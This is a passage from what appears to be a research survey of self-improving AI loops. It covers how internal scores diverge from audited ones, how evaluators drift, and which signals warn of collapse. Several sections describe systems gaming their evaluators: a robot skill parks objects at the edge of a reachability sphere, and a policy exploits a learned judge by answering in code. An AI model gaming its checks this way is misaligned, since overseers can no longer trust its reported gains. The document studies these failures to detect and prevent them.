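The finding most relevant to co-adapting loops is that only ten studies (11%) reported both internal and audited scores for the same rounds. Comparing the two would show whether the internal score rose while the audited score did not. Even among the 45 studies that claimed gains accumulated over time, only seven reported both.

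In 14 of the 90 studies, the system could change its own evaluator, scoring guide or tests, and eight of those studies reported no fixed external reference for the changes. Without such a reference, rising scores could be the result of a more lenient evaluator.

The coding itself had problems. An AI assistant first coded all the papers, and a human then coded a random sample of 30 without seeing its answers. (Chen, Zhu and Zheng later excluded one of the 30 because its loop had never run.) A third reader settled their 177 disagreements without knowing which answers came from whom, and sided with the human in 174. The assistant was right on 81% of the sample's 900 items.

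Chen, Zhu and Zheng corrected the codes in the sample and tightened the coding rules for the other studies, but no human checked most of those studies' codes. The remaining errors probably make the studies look better than they are. In the checked sample, 41% of the studies used tasks that had played no part in selection, compared with 64% outside it. The true figure for all 90 studies is therefore probably below 60%. The evidence that few studies repeated their runs is stronger, although the sample is small and its figure of 14% has a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 31%.

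Searching for the phrase also misses similar work that doesn't use it. R-Zero, *Absolute Zero* and Multi-Agent Evolve are not among the 114 studies, so the percentages don't describe self-play research directly. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found a similar pattern in 20 established works that another survey had picked out, 18 of them from outside their search. Of the 20, 95% tested the final system on tasks that were at least partly separate, while 25% audited repeated runs.

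None of this shows that the loops don't work. Researchers may have run controls without reporting them, and the omission doesn't mean that the controls failed. A paper that claims only a better final system doesn't need repeated runs of the loop. In 24 of the 114 studies, researchers reported internal gains that carried over only partly or not at all. This count is not a failure rate, because most of the studies didn't report the scores needed to tell whether gains carried over. Six of the 24 cases also concerned a baseline, a rejected candidate or a version with something removed, rather than the proposed method.

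### Three loops whose gains did not fully carry over

A gain can fail to carry over because of selection noise, meaning the winning score was partly luck. It can also fail because of coupling, meaning the change does improve the score, but only with the particular tasks, evaluator or other parts it adapted to. Repeating the test under the same conditions will expose luck, but a coupled gain will appear again, so detecting coupling requires different tasks or a different evaluator.

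In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Jiaming Wang (2026) used coding agents to improve a simulated kitchen robot. Its main task, which required about 15 steps, was to move mustard and mayonnaise from a counter to the top shelf of a fridge. The agents studied the robot's failures, rewrote its skills and installed new models. A new skill had to fix the recorded failure and then pass trials on new scenes and on a separate task that the agents never saw. The loop ran for 123 rounds and kept accepting changes, but the robot never completed the fridge task.

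Some of the accepted changes succeeded because of noise or weak tests. When Wang repeated trials in which the old and new versions had got different results, nearly half of the differences disappeared. In other cases, the old version already did so well on the new scenes that the rules required no improvement there. About two dozen changes passed this way, based on failures that the agents had already seen.

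The clearest case of coupling was in a test of whether the robot could reach an object. The evaluator counted everything within a sphere around the base of the arm as reachable, and one skill learned to park the robot with the object exactly at the limit. In hundreds of its recorded successes, the object was within a millimetre of the sphere's surface, but the arm could not then grasp it. Repeating the test would have given the same result, because these successes were not due to luck.

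There was also a third problem, which was neither noise nor coupling. In round 118, the loop accepted a better way of grasping that had won repeated comparisons on unseen scenes. The next five rounds still brought no successes on any task, because the robot rarely got far enough to use it. For a change to one step,

change in task success = chance of reaching the step × improvement in the step × chance of finishing afterwards

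If a robot reaches a step in 10% of attempts and completes the task 5% of the time after passing that step, raising the step's success rate by 30 percentage points raises overall success by only 0.15 percentage points. A real gain in one part of a task can therefore be hard to detect in the overall success rate.

This was a single run. Humans repaired the testing system 113 times, about twice for every skill change the loop accepted, and Wang switched the agents to a different model partway through. Wang can therefore explain how the failures happened but not how much each one contributed.

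A harness is the prompts, tools and code around a language model that let it work as an agent. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods that revise a harness using tasks from the Harvey LAB benchmark. The paper's own method, also called RRSI, adds regularizers, which are constraints meant to stop the harness from fitting those tasks too closely. The paper tests the finished harnesses on Harvey LAB tasks not used for the revisions and on three other agent benchmarks.

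| Version | Tasks used for revision | Average on three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness | – | 39.7 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 |
| RRSI without its regularizers | 92.8 | 40.3 |

Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that the version without regularizers had the highest internal score of any they tested, but it was barely better than the original harness on the other benchmarks. A developer who chose by internal score would have picked the wrong version. The four rival methods also raised their internal scores by more than RRSI did, but on the other benchmarks the best of them gained 0.9 points and two fell below the original harness.

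The unused Harvey LAB tasks help separate the two explanations. RRSI gained 2.3 points on them, and the other methods scored about as well. Luck on the revision tasks should not carry over to new ones, so the other methods' weak results elsewhere look more like coupling to one kind of task than selection noise. Holding back some tasks from the same benchmark would therefore not have revealed the problem. But Xia, Han and colleagues did not report audits of repeated runs, so chance could account for some of the differences.

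*The Trinity* (2026) describes a loop that refines a multimodal agent's modules, updates its training tasks and collects new attempts. The first iteration brought the largest gains. Over the next three iterations, the agent's average score rose by 9.4 points on 28 training benchmarks and by 6.4 points on 16 benchmarks it had not trained on, so roughly two thirds of the later gain carried over.

If the unseen benchmarks played no part in choosing versions, selection noise probably doesn't explain the 6.4 points, because averaging over 16 benchmarks removes much of the noise. The missing 3 points are harder to interpret because they could reflect coupling to the training tasks, luck in the training scores, or the choice of benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks could matter because the unseen average leaves out two robot benchmarks, and some groups of training benchmarks improved less than others.

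Other systems show wider gaps. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe ECG-RSI, a loop for reading heart recordings. Over three rounds, its error rate on the feedback data fell from 39.6% to 21.3%, but its gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.1 points to 3.0 and then 0.4, and three of the benchmarks got worse in the last round. The first round clearly helped, so comparing only the first and last versions would have made the whole run look like a success.

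Gains on a target benchmark can also come with losses elsewhere. *RSI-Env* (2026) reports that this sometimes happened in the environment it introduces, where agents retrain models and revise their own harnesses. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) tests systems at five distances from their training conditions and finds that existing methods' gains are inconsistent across them.

### A safer way to reuse a benchmark

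*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a loop can accept a change that doesn't help. It may pick the luckiest of several candidates in one round. It may run so many tests that some give the wrong result by chance. And if it uses the same evaluation tasks in every round, later candidates may adapt to those tasks. Standard corrections for multiple testing deal with the first two problems but not the third, because they assume that the candidates don't depend on the evaluation tasks.

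Two methods from 2015 addressed the same problem for human analysts by limiting what each test reveals about the held-out data. The reusable holdout, by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, lets analysts check many findings against the same held-out data. It adds noise to some answers and reveals almost nothing when the held-out data agree with the training data. The Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed for competition leaderboards, shows a new score only when an entry clearly beats the previous best.

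Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, goes further. After each round, the part of the loop that proposes changes is told only which candidate was promoted, if any. It receives no scores or failed evaluation tasks, but has unrestricted access to separate development data.

For pass-or-fail tasks, REUSE compares each candidate with the current system and counts only the tasks on which their results differ. A candidate that is no better should win at most about half of these. Suppose the two systems differ on 40 tasks and the candidate wins 28. Coin flips would produce at least 28 wins 0.8% of the time, so an ordinary test with a 5% threshold would accept the candidate.

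REUSE sets a much stricter threshold, because its 5% has to cover every promotion in the whole run. In round *t*, after *p* earlier promotions and with *K* candidates per round, the error allowance for one comparison is

*δ* = *α* / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × *C*]

where *α* is the error rate for the whole run and *C* is the number of comparisons that could have arisen by this point. With *α* = 5% and eight candidates, the first-round allowance is about 0.16%, so the candidate with 28 wins would fail.

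By round 10, after two promotions, the allowance is far smaller. The promotions could have happened in any two of the nine earlier rounds, which gives 36 possibilities. Each promotion could have gone to any of eight candidates, which gives 64 combinations for each pair of rounds. There are also eight new candidates to test. *C* is therefore 36 × 64 × 8 = 18,432, and the allowance is about two in a billion.

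The proposing part sees only past decisions from the evaluation, so its candidates depend on the evaluation tasks only through those decisions. REUSE allows in advance for every possible sequence of decisions, which makes it safe to reuse the tasks. If the evaluation tasks are a random sample that was not used in development, then with probability at least 1 − *α*, every promotion in the run is a true improvement on the wider population of tasks.

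The cost is that REUSE will miss small improvements. The smallest gain that it can reliably detect is about

√(2*d* × ln(2/*δ*) / *n*)

where *d* is the share of tasks on which the two systems differ and *n* is the number of evaluation tasks. If they differ on 10% of 2,000 tasks, this is 2.7 points in the first round and 4.5 points in round 10 of the example. With 10,000 tasks, the figures fall to 1.2 and 2.0 points. Many benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks, which would be too few to confirm most of the gains that loops report in a single round.

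Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that predicts the type of forest cover on a piece of land. A language model suggested up to eight changes to the program in each of 200 rounds. The researchers ran every method 30 times with 2,000 evaluation examples and 30 times with 10,000, then used 50,000 separate examples to estimate which promotions were real improvements. Up to 20.7% of the promotions were false under the other methods, compared with none under REUSE.

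The final program from REUSE was within 0.04 percentage points of the best result from any other method. False promotions therefore seem to have done little harm to the final result in this experiment, and the main benefit of REUSE was that developers could trust each step. REUSE may also be stricter than many loops need. Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that studies of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, and of Kaggle competitions found less overfitting from reusing test data than worst-case theory predicts.

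Predicting forest cover is also much simpler than self-play, because correct answers are plentiful and neither the tasks nor the grader changes. The guarantee covers only the score a given grader assigns on tasks like those in the evaluation set. A rule like REUSE could have filtered out many of the robot trials that turned out to be luck, but it would not have fixed the reach test, because more trials would only have confirmed that the robot reliably stopped at the edge of the sphere.

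## Whether a changing evaluator can stay tied to its target

Supporters of co-adaptation think a loop can improve its evaluator without letting it drift, and critics of learned evaluators doubt this. They disagree mainly about what ties the evaluator to real quality while it changes.

### Why scores from different rounds are not comparable

The scores from J-Zero's judge can shift between rounds even if its rankings stay the same. Chu and colleagues use a loss that depends only on the difference between the raw scores of two answers to the same task, so adding 1 to every raw score leaves the loss unchanged. But the policy is trained on a 0-to-1 scale, where a raw score of 0 becomes 0.50 and a raw score of 1 becomes 0.73. The same average answer could therefore score 0.50 in one round and 0.73 in the next. Training doesn't push the scores upwards in this way, but nothing in the loss prevents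 it.

A uniform shift does little harm to the policy under GRPO, but it makes the curve of average scores over time uninformative.

Even if the old and new evaluators rank answers the same way, gains measured by one may not be comparable with gains measured by the other. Suppose the old evaluator scores three answers 2, 4 and 6. If the new one scores them 5, 9 and 13, each new score is twice the old one plus 1, so gains on one scale convert exactly into gains on the other. If it scores them 5, 6 and 13, the order is the same, but two equal steps have become steps of 1 and 7. Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that a conversion that preserves only the order doesn't preserve the size of a gain. Scoring every round's saved answers with one frozen evaluator would put them on one scale, but that evaluator could still be wrong about which answers are good.

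### How much of the evaluator's bias reaches the audit

Chen, Zhu and Zheng also work out how far a shared bias distorts an audit. They split the loop evaluator's error into random noise and a systematic bias, such as a preference for long or plausible answers. They write λ for the fraction of this bias that the audit's grader shares. If the rest of the audit's error averages zero for every system the loop could select, then on average

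audited gain − true gain = λ × growth in the loop evaluator's bias

Only growth in the evaluator's bias distorts the measured gain. If the evaluator always gives ten points too many, the extra points cancel when the earlier score is subtracted from the later one. The table shows two invented cases in which the bias grows by ten points.

| True gain | Gain on the loop's own evaluator | Audited gain, λ = 0 | Audited gain, λ = 0.5 | Audited gain, λ = 1 |
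|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +12 | +2 | +7 | +12 |
| −4 | +6 | −4 | +1 | +6 |

With λ = 1, the audit gives the same result as the loop's own evaluation. With λ = 0.5, it more than triples the gain in the first case and changes a loss to a small gain in the second.

Estimating λ requires a reference grader whose errors have nothing to do with the bias. Chen, Zhu and Zheng suggest a program that checks the claimed property, a panel of experts with measured agreement, or a fixed set of labelled examples. If all three graders score the first and last systems, and noise is small, the formula gives

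λ ≈ (audit's gain − reference's gain) / (loop evaluator's gain − reference's gain)

Zhou's experiment with hidden mathematics answers gives a rough estimate of λ. Accuracy barely changed, so almost all of the rise in the pass rate was bias. The share of wrong answers accepted rose by 0.255 for the training judge, 0.248 for a larger judge from the same Qwen family, 0.154 for the Gemma judge and 0.088 for the Llama judge. Dividing each of the other judges' figures by the training judge's gives a λ of about 0.97 for the larger Qwen judge, 0.60 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama. The estimates come from one run and depend on the judges having treated right answers the same way throughout.

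Changing the model family therefore reduced λ in this case but didn't bring it to zero. Judges from different families can have the same weakness. How much of a bias a model shares can also vary with its prompt and the task, so a λ measured on mathematics may not hold for essays. Open-ended tasks often have no reference grader, so λ is hardest to estimate where developers rely most on learned judges.

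### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluator

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) allows the evaluator to change only at set points, and only if labelled examples support the change. The name combines the Red Queen hypothesis from biology, that species must keep evolving because their competitors do, with the Gödel machine, an older theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself.

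The system searches for a better harness around a fixed language model. Each version in the search contains task agents such as a paper writer, evaluators such as a paper reviewer, and a meta-agent that edits the code. The task agents serve as the policy.

1. **Freeze the evaluator.** The same evaluator grades every task agent until the next checkpoint. The period between replacements is called an epoch.
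2. **Search.** The system either edits an existing version to make a new one or tests an existing version on one task. It favours editing versions whose descendants have done well. Some edits change the evaluator, so the search also produces challengers.
3. **Test the challengers.** At a checkpoint, the system compares evaluators on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers with real accept-or-reject decisions. The meta-agent never sees these results.
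4. **Replace the evaluator if a challenger scores higher.** If there is a tie, the current evaluator stays.
5. **Erase the old evaluator's scores.** The system deletes every score that depended on the replaced evaluator and recalculates its rankings.

Step 4 uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + right, 1 + wrong) distribution. If the current evaluator is right on 40 of 50 examples, its estimate is about 0.69. A challenger that is right on 9 of 10 has an estimate of about 0.64, so it does not replace the current evaluator.

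Step 5 erases the old reviewer's scores because a new reviewer changes the scale. Suppose the old reviewer accepted 18 of one writer's 20 papers, and a stricter new reviewer accepts 6 of another writer's 10. If the system kept both records, the first writer would stay ahead by 90% to 60%, even if the new reviewer would accept only 40% of the first writer's papers. The system keeps the papers themselves, and the new reviewer scores them if the search returns to their writer. It also keeps results from real tests, because they don't depend on the reviewer.

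When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores in a control run, the rankings before and after the evaluator was replaced correlated at 0.90 or higher, so the new evaluator had little influence on the search. Erasing scores requires extra evaluations, so the checkpoints become less frequent as a run goes on. With checkpoints after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on evaluations, a run of *B* evaluations redoes at most 2*B* scores.

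The rule also limits how much worse a new evaluator can be. If every estimate is within *η* of the evaluator's true score on the labelled set, then

new evaluator's true score ≥ old evaluator's true score − 2*η*

If the estimates are accurate to within 3 points, a replacement evaluator can be at most 6 points worse than the one it replaces. But this guarantee covers only the labelled examples. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that such a set of examples makes the evaluators comparable with each other, but not the outputs they grade.

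### Coding: better on the labelled set, but not on new patches

The coder already had real tests to learn from, so the reviewer was an additional signal. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the final coder passed 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for a search that used only the tests. On Polyglot, a larger set of programming exercises, the system passed 119 of 166 tasks and the baseline passed 116, and the system used fewer search tokens. The differences in tasks passed are small enough on both benchmarks that chance could explain them.

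Iacob and colleagues also compared the reviewers' verdicts during the DeepSWE search with the real test results. The table lists the reviewers in the order they first took over.

| Reviewer | Score on labelled set | Passing patches accepted | Failing patches accepted | Failing patches judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 95.6% | 100.0% | 26 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 94.1% | 92.9% | 14 |
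| 4 | 0.22 | 91.6% | 83.8% | 37 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 88.9% | 81.8% | 33 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 92.0% | 92.0% | 25 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 35.0% | 20.8% | 298 |

The sixth reviewer scored much higher than the fifth on the labelled set but was no better at rejecting the coder's failing patches. Only the last reviewer rejected most of them, and it also rejected most of the patches that passed. On patches that it and an earlier reviewer had both judged, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on passing and failing patches) was 0.64, compared with 0.52 for the earlier reviewers and 0.50 for guessing.

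The winning coder appeared after only three replacements, when the reviewer was still accepting nearly everything. The reviewer's verdicts are therefore unlikely to explain the coder's lead, if the lead is real. Working on the reviewer may instead have improved the coder directly, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected code that both roles used.

### Papers and proofs: what happens without the system's own grader

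Paper writing is a harder test because no program can check whether a paper is good. Four automated reviewers accepted an average of 40.5% of the papers by the system's best writer, compared with 21.8% for a writer developed under a fixed reviewer. Without the system's own reviewer, which was one of the four, the averages are 43.7% and 25.7%, so the lead doesn't depend on the system grading itself.

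But the other reviewers may share its bias. All four ran on GPT-5.5, as did the writers. One accepted 86% of the best writer's papers, while another accepted 5%. No human expert graded any of them. The baseline was also weak, because its fixed reviewer was right on only 63% of held-out human papers and accepted 1% of the finished writer's work. The comparison shows that a better reviewer helps the writer, but not that the reviewer has to keep changing. To test that, Iacob and colleagues could freeze a good reviewer from the start.

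A smaller experiment with another model did show a fixed reviewer's limit. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, although it was right on only 78% of the labelled human papers. Its scores could no longer help the search choose between writers.

The system's own grader matters more in proof writing. Each prover attempted 20 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and three automated graders marked every proof out of 7. The comparison includes IMO25, a hand-engineered proof-writing system.

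| Prover | Mean score, all three graders | Mean score without the system's own grader | Full marks from the other two graders | Full marks from the system's own grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO25 | 4.07 | 4.08 | 55% | 55% |
| Search with a fixed grader | 3.73 | 3.60 | 45% | 45% |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | 4.33 | 4.03 | 42.5% | 60% |

The system has the best mean score when all three graders are counted. Without its own grader, its mean is 4.03, just below IMO25's 4.08. The last two columns matter most because the search counted a proof as a success only if it earned full marks. The system's own grader gave full marks to 60% of its proofs, while the other two graders gave full marks to 42.5% on average. The graders agreed on the other two provers.

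The prover may therefore have adapted to its grader's particular errors. Or its grader may be correctly giving high marks to good proofs that the other graders mark too low, since its marks were the closest to human marks on a separate set of proofs. Human marks for the new proofs would show which explanation is right. With only 20 problems, the mean scores have standard errors of about 0.4, so none of the differences between them is clear.

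In a separate ablation with another model, the full system had a mean proof score of 3.60. Two controls that never replaced the grader guiding the search scored 2.64 and 3.05. These results favour replacing the grader, but the intervals are wide. The evolved graders agreed with human marks on 67.3% of proofs in the full system, and on 56.0% and 65.7% in the two controls, so a nearly equal grader could evolve without replacement.

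### Going beyond the labelled set

In a plain-language account on their laboratory's website, Iacob and colleagues say that the labelled set keeps the evaluator from drifting freely but also limits improvement to qualities that the labels can measure. They propose adding other objectives and keeping the labels mainly as a safeguard.

They tried this with the paper reviewer. Language-model reviewers often accept AI-written papers too readily, and the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted them at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human papers. After each replacement, the system therefore collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The new objective was

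½ × accuracy on accepted human papers + ¼ × accuracy on rejected human papers + ¼ × share of collected AI papers rejected

The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29–31% of AI-written ones. Its accuracy on human papers fell from 84% before the change to 80%. Iacob and colleagues treat the similar acceptance rates as a correction of the reviewer's bias. That interpretation depends on the AI-written papers being about as good as the human ones, which nobody checked. The last term rewards rejecting every collected paper, including any that deserved acceptance, so a quarter of the objective is not based on ground truth.

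### Testing J-Zero's two ordering assumptions

J-Zero bases its training pairs on the assumptions that the policy's answer is better than the task generator's and that an answer assembled from subtasks is better than a direct one. It doesn't use labelled examples to check each new judge.

The first assumption could fail if a task is so hard that both models answer badly, especially early on, since they start as copies of the same model. A more serious problem arises if the policy exploits the judge. If the policy answered everything in Python code, as in the experiments by Kuba and colleagues, the generator's plain answer could be better, but the pair would train the judge to prefer the code. Although the judge doesn't label these pairs, its errors could still reach the labels through the policy it helped to train.

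An answer assembled from subtasks can be worse than a direct one. The separate answers may contradict each other, and a poem or a short piece of advice may lose its tone when a model writes it in parts. If each of five subtasks has an independent 90% chance of a correct answer, all five will be correct only 59% of the time, so a policy that gets the whole task right 70% of the time would do better answering the task directly. The task generator also has to split the task and combine the results, but the loop never trains it to do either.

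Chu and colleagues tested both assumptions by having Claude Opus 4.8, which was not used in training, compare the answers in every pair from the 4B run. They showed it each pair in both orders and excluded ties.

| Pair | First iteration | Later iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's answer against generator's answer | Intended answer preferred in 87.9% of pairs | Falls to about 66% |
| Assembled answer against direct answer | Intended answer preferred in 21.1% of pairs | Below 50% until the fourth iteration, then rises to about 70–80% |

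The loop uses equal numbers of the two kinds of pair, so only about 55% of the first iteration's labels matched the outside judge's preference, barely better than chance. The labels improved later, which fits the frozen-judge test, where the full system pulled ahead only after the third iteration.

Chu and colleagues attribute the fall from 87.9% to 66% to harder tasks, which neither model answers well. But a policy learning to exploit the judge would produce the same fall. The rise for assembled answers is more encouraging because it suggests that the policy learned to solve the subtasks reliably.

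The loop also tolerated many wrong labels. The system's overall average was 36.62 when the judge was trained only on pairs of assembled and direct answers, compared with 34.54 when the judge was frozen and 37.59 when it was trained on both kinds of pair. A developer could improve the early labels by leaving out assembled answers until an outside judge prefers them, but this would add the outside judge to the loop. The check is also limited because Claude could share some of the training judge's bias.

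### JET: change the evaluator first, then freeze it

*JET* (Teng, Cai and An, 2026) avoids drift during the search by freezing the judge before the search begins. The judge is a program that extracts evidence from an agent's actions, asks a language model to assess it, and adjusts the resulting score. A code-writing model revised this program for 20 rounds, using attempts to buy clothes in WebShop, a simulated online shop that supplies the true reward for each attempt. The researchers then used the frozen judge to guide 40 rounds of changes to a shopping agent's program. In these rounds, the agent had to buy garden, beauty, electronic and grocery products, and the search had no access to the true rewards.

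The researchers ran each method five times and tested the finished programs on new tasks. The table gives the average true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What guided the search | Starting from a basic program | Starting from a program optimized for clothing |
|---|---|---|
| No separate judge | 0.626 | 0.639 |
| Judge with a fixed scoring guide | 0.701 | 0.670 |
| Judge developed on clothing tasks | 0.792 | 0.695 |

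In the first row, the same model wrote and scored the changes when the search began from the basic program, and the clothing program received no further changes.

Most of the advantage came from the search producing better programs under the evolved judge's scores and written feedback, rather than from better final choices. If the search with the fixed scoring guide had always ended by choosing its best program, the gap on the tasks used for the search would have shrunk by only about 10%.

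The evolved judge became less accurate outside clothing. Its average error was 0.117 on new clothing attempts, 0.168 on attempts by programs developed under the other judge, and 0.184 on attempts by programs it had guided itself. The other judge's error was about 0.225 on both of the last two sets, so the last set wasn't simply harder to score. Some of the evolved judge's extra error on that set may therefore come from programs adapting to it. The evolved judge still selected the best available program in every run.

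JET worked partly because the scoring rule stayed the same when the products changed. A version of the judge that never called a language model predicted rewards slightly better than the full version, so its code had captured much of WebShop's rule. In a second test, where a controller had to push a block onto a target, the judge recovered the exact scoring rule in its first round of development. Teng and colleagues have not tested JET on tasks with a different scoring rule, or where success depends on something the judge cannot observe.

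### What each design needs from outside

| Design | When the evaluator changes | Outside reference | Where the reference may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | At checkpoints, if a challenger does better on the labelled set | Human decisions or marks for papers and proofs, and test results for DeepSWE patches | The system's own outputs may contain errors that are rare in the labelled set |
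| J-Zero | In every iteration | A reward model trained before the loop began, and benchmarks for choosing when to stop | The loop has no outside check on its pair labels during training |
| JET | Only before the search begins | True rewards on similar tasks | The new tasks may need a different scoring rule |

The Red Queen Gödel Machine has the strongest protection against drift while the evaluator is changing. However, the DeepSWE reviewers show that a better score on labelled examples may not carry over to the outputs that matter. JET keeps the scale fixed, but would not suit a task where what counts as a good answer changes as the policy improves. J-Zero needs the least outside information during training, so the evidence for it depends most on the final graders.

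Those graders were language models for J-Zero's open-ended tasks and for the Red Queen papers and proofs. Nobody has measured λ for any of them, so it isn't clear how much of the reported gains comes from shared bias. JET's final scores are true rewards, but its judge was frozen during the search. None of the three projects had experts grade successive rounds of open-ended work produced under a changing evaluator, so we don't know whether such an evaluator stays tied to human judgements of quality.

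## Whether the loop's own measurements give early warning

Nobody can audit a loop at every step, so a measurement the loop already records would be useful if it changed before the independent score fell. Such a signal can raise a false alarm in a healthy run or miss a real decline. It may also stop being informative once the loop trains on it.

### The gap between agreement and accuracy

Pu and colleagues track the policy's average reward for agreeing with itself minus its average true accuracy over the training tasks. Suppose the policy answers a task 16 times, and 12 of the answers are 7 and four are 9. Each answer's reward is the fraction of the 16 that match it, so the 7s earn 12/16 each, the 9s earn 4/16 each, and the average reward is 0.625. The gap is −0.125 if 7 is right (accuracy 0.75) and 0.375 if 9 is right (accuracy 0.25).

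The reward is the same in both cases, and watching it over time doesn't help much either. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that every reward based on a model's own confidence or agreement strengthens the model's initial preferences, whether right or wrong.

Calculating the gap therefore requires some ground truth. A learning loop that uses Python tasks gets it with little extra work, because the interpreter runs every program even when the reward ignores the result. R-Zero has no such source, so the R-Zero paper treats GPT-4o's answers to samples of 200 problems as correct. A sample of that size can detect a large change, since the standard error of the accuracy is at most about 0.035. But a gap measured this way depends on a small outside audit, so it isn't a purely internal signal.

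The gap also misses some collapses. If a program checks the policy's answers, the reward equals the accuracy, so the gap is always zero. Yet on the Python task, policies with program-checked rewards also collapsed when there was no gate.

### Loosening the gate by degrees

To test how much contamination the loop could tolerate, Pu and colleagues let in a fixed share of the programs that failed the gate's two-run check, trying seven shares from 0% to 100%. The policy learned from agreement and the task generator from its own claimed outputs, so neither reward used the interpreter's output.

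When the gate let in 5% of the failing programs, the gap late in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on held-out output-prediction problems fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy was still 0.651 when the gate let in 20%, but only 0.004 at 40%. The gap therefore changed sharply at a much lower level of contamination than accuracy did.

These figures compare separate runs late in training, not successive moments in one run, so they don't quite show an earlier response. Part of the jump may also come from the invalid tasks. If a program prints something different each time it runs, no answer can be reliably right, so the gap on that task can be large even if the policy has not become worse at valid tasks.

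As a predictor of collapse, the gap was a false alarm in the runs with 5% to 20% leakage, because accuracy held up until the end. The gap would probably also be misleading in a case reported by He and colleagues, where training on small, specialized datasets didn't cause a collapse even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong.

The experiment also shows how a broad average can hide a failure. Pu and colleagues calculated a second score that mixed output prediction with easier and less closely related problems. At 40% leakage, output prediction had collapsed, yet this average had risen slightly from its starting value, from 0.313 to 0.329. Comparing it with the strictly gated run, which reached 0.619, would have exposed the problem, but a developer with a single run can't make that comparison. Reporting each type of problem separately is an easier safeguard.

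In a further run, they kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then let in 5% of the failing programs, to test whether a policy that had already stabilized could tolerate some bad tasks. Accuracy kept pace with the strictly gated run until step 400, but it was 0.420 against that run's 0.674 by step 450, and 0.481 against 0.686 at step 500.

A warning would have been useful during the 250 steps before the difference appeared, but Pu and colleagues report only accuracy for this run, so it isn't clear whether the gap rose in time. Oddly, loosening the gate late did more harm than the same leakage from the start, which left accuracy at 0.668. They don't report repeated runs, so this result could be chance.

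### Entropy, variety and the share of tasks admitted

Some signals, such as policy entropy, can be measured without knowing the correct answers. Policy entropy measures how uncertain a model is about each next word or part of a word. It is the average of −log(probability) over what the model writes, so it would be 0.69 if every choice had a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 if every probability were 0.9. Very low entropy is a reasonable concern because GRPO learns nothing from a group of identical answers.

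*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) reports entropy for three runs of the Absolute Zero system. Two were ordinary runs with 3B and 7B models. In the third, a 3B model was trained only on solving tasks, not on writing them. Entropy fell in all three, but more slowly in the third. Chae and colleagues suggest that training both roles puts twice as much pressure on the model. In the ordinary runs, entropy stayed higher when the model was writing tasks than when it was solving them.

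However, these loops were not collapsing. The trained models beat their base models when each had only a few attempts per problem. The base models did better with many attempts, but that difference was not statistically significant. Falling entropy may have reflected a real loss of variety, but it would have been a false alarm for collapse.

Accuracy can also decline without any warning from entropy. When Chae and colleagues changed the generator's reward to favour tasks that the policy solved half the time, final validation accuracy was 2% lower but entropy hardly differed. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger decline in a loop modelled on R-Zero and run for 15 rounds, with true answers for grading. Held-out accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. Policy entropy, reward variance and two measures of variety in wording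 fluctuated without giving any warning.

The variety of the policy's solutions followed the decline more closely. Wang and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 500 held-out problems and counted the distinct correct ones. The average was 2.7 in rounds 2 and 3, 2.6 at the accuracy peak and 1.4 in round 15. Most of the fall came after the peak, so this measure confirmed the decline but gave little advance notice. Computing it also requires the correct answers to the held-out problems.

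Recording the share of proposed tasks that enter the training pool takes no extra work, but a low share doesn't mean collapse. The share ended below 1% even in the most accurate of the seven runs by Pu and colleagues. It was about as low in the runs with up to 20% leakage and rose only in those that had collapsed.

Pu and colleagues attribute the rise to the policy getting worse. The loop selects tasks of suitable difficulty, and more tasks are difficult for a weaker policy. A developer might mistake the rise for evidence that the generator had produced new material, when the policy had already got worse.

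### How much is new in each round

Wang and colleagues propose a different signal, which they call learnable information gain. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) had already argued that self-play stagnates when the amount of learnable information stops growing. Wang and colleagues estimate how much is new by training a small separate language model, with 160 million parameters, on the questions and answers from one round. They then test how well it predicts the text of the next round:

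gain in round *t* = average cost of round *t*'s text − average cost of round *t* − 1's text

The loss is the small model's average −log(probability) over the words or parts of words in the text. If the loss is 1.2 on the old round and 1.5 on the new one, the gain is 0.3. The alarm goes off when the gain falls below 10% of its first-round value, and training stops if the gain stays below that threshold for two rounds in a row.

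In the 15-round loop, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. By round 8, accuracy had fallen from 43.0% to 38.3%. Wang and colleagues date the decline to round 9 and so report six rounds of warning, but the actual warning was shorter.

They then monitored five other methods. Across all six, the alarm came one to four rounds before the peak. The table shows the accuracy of the policy that each stopping rule would have kept, with its round in brackets. The held-out rule stops when accuracy on labelled problems has not improved for two rounds, then keeps the best policy so far.

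| Method | Last round | Stopped by information gain | Stopped by held-out accuracy | Best round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
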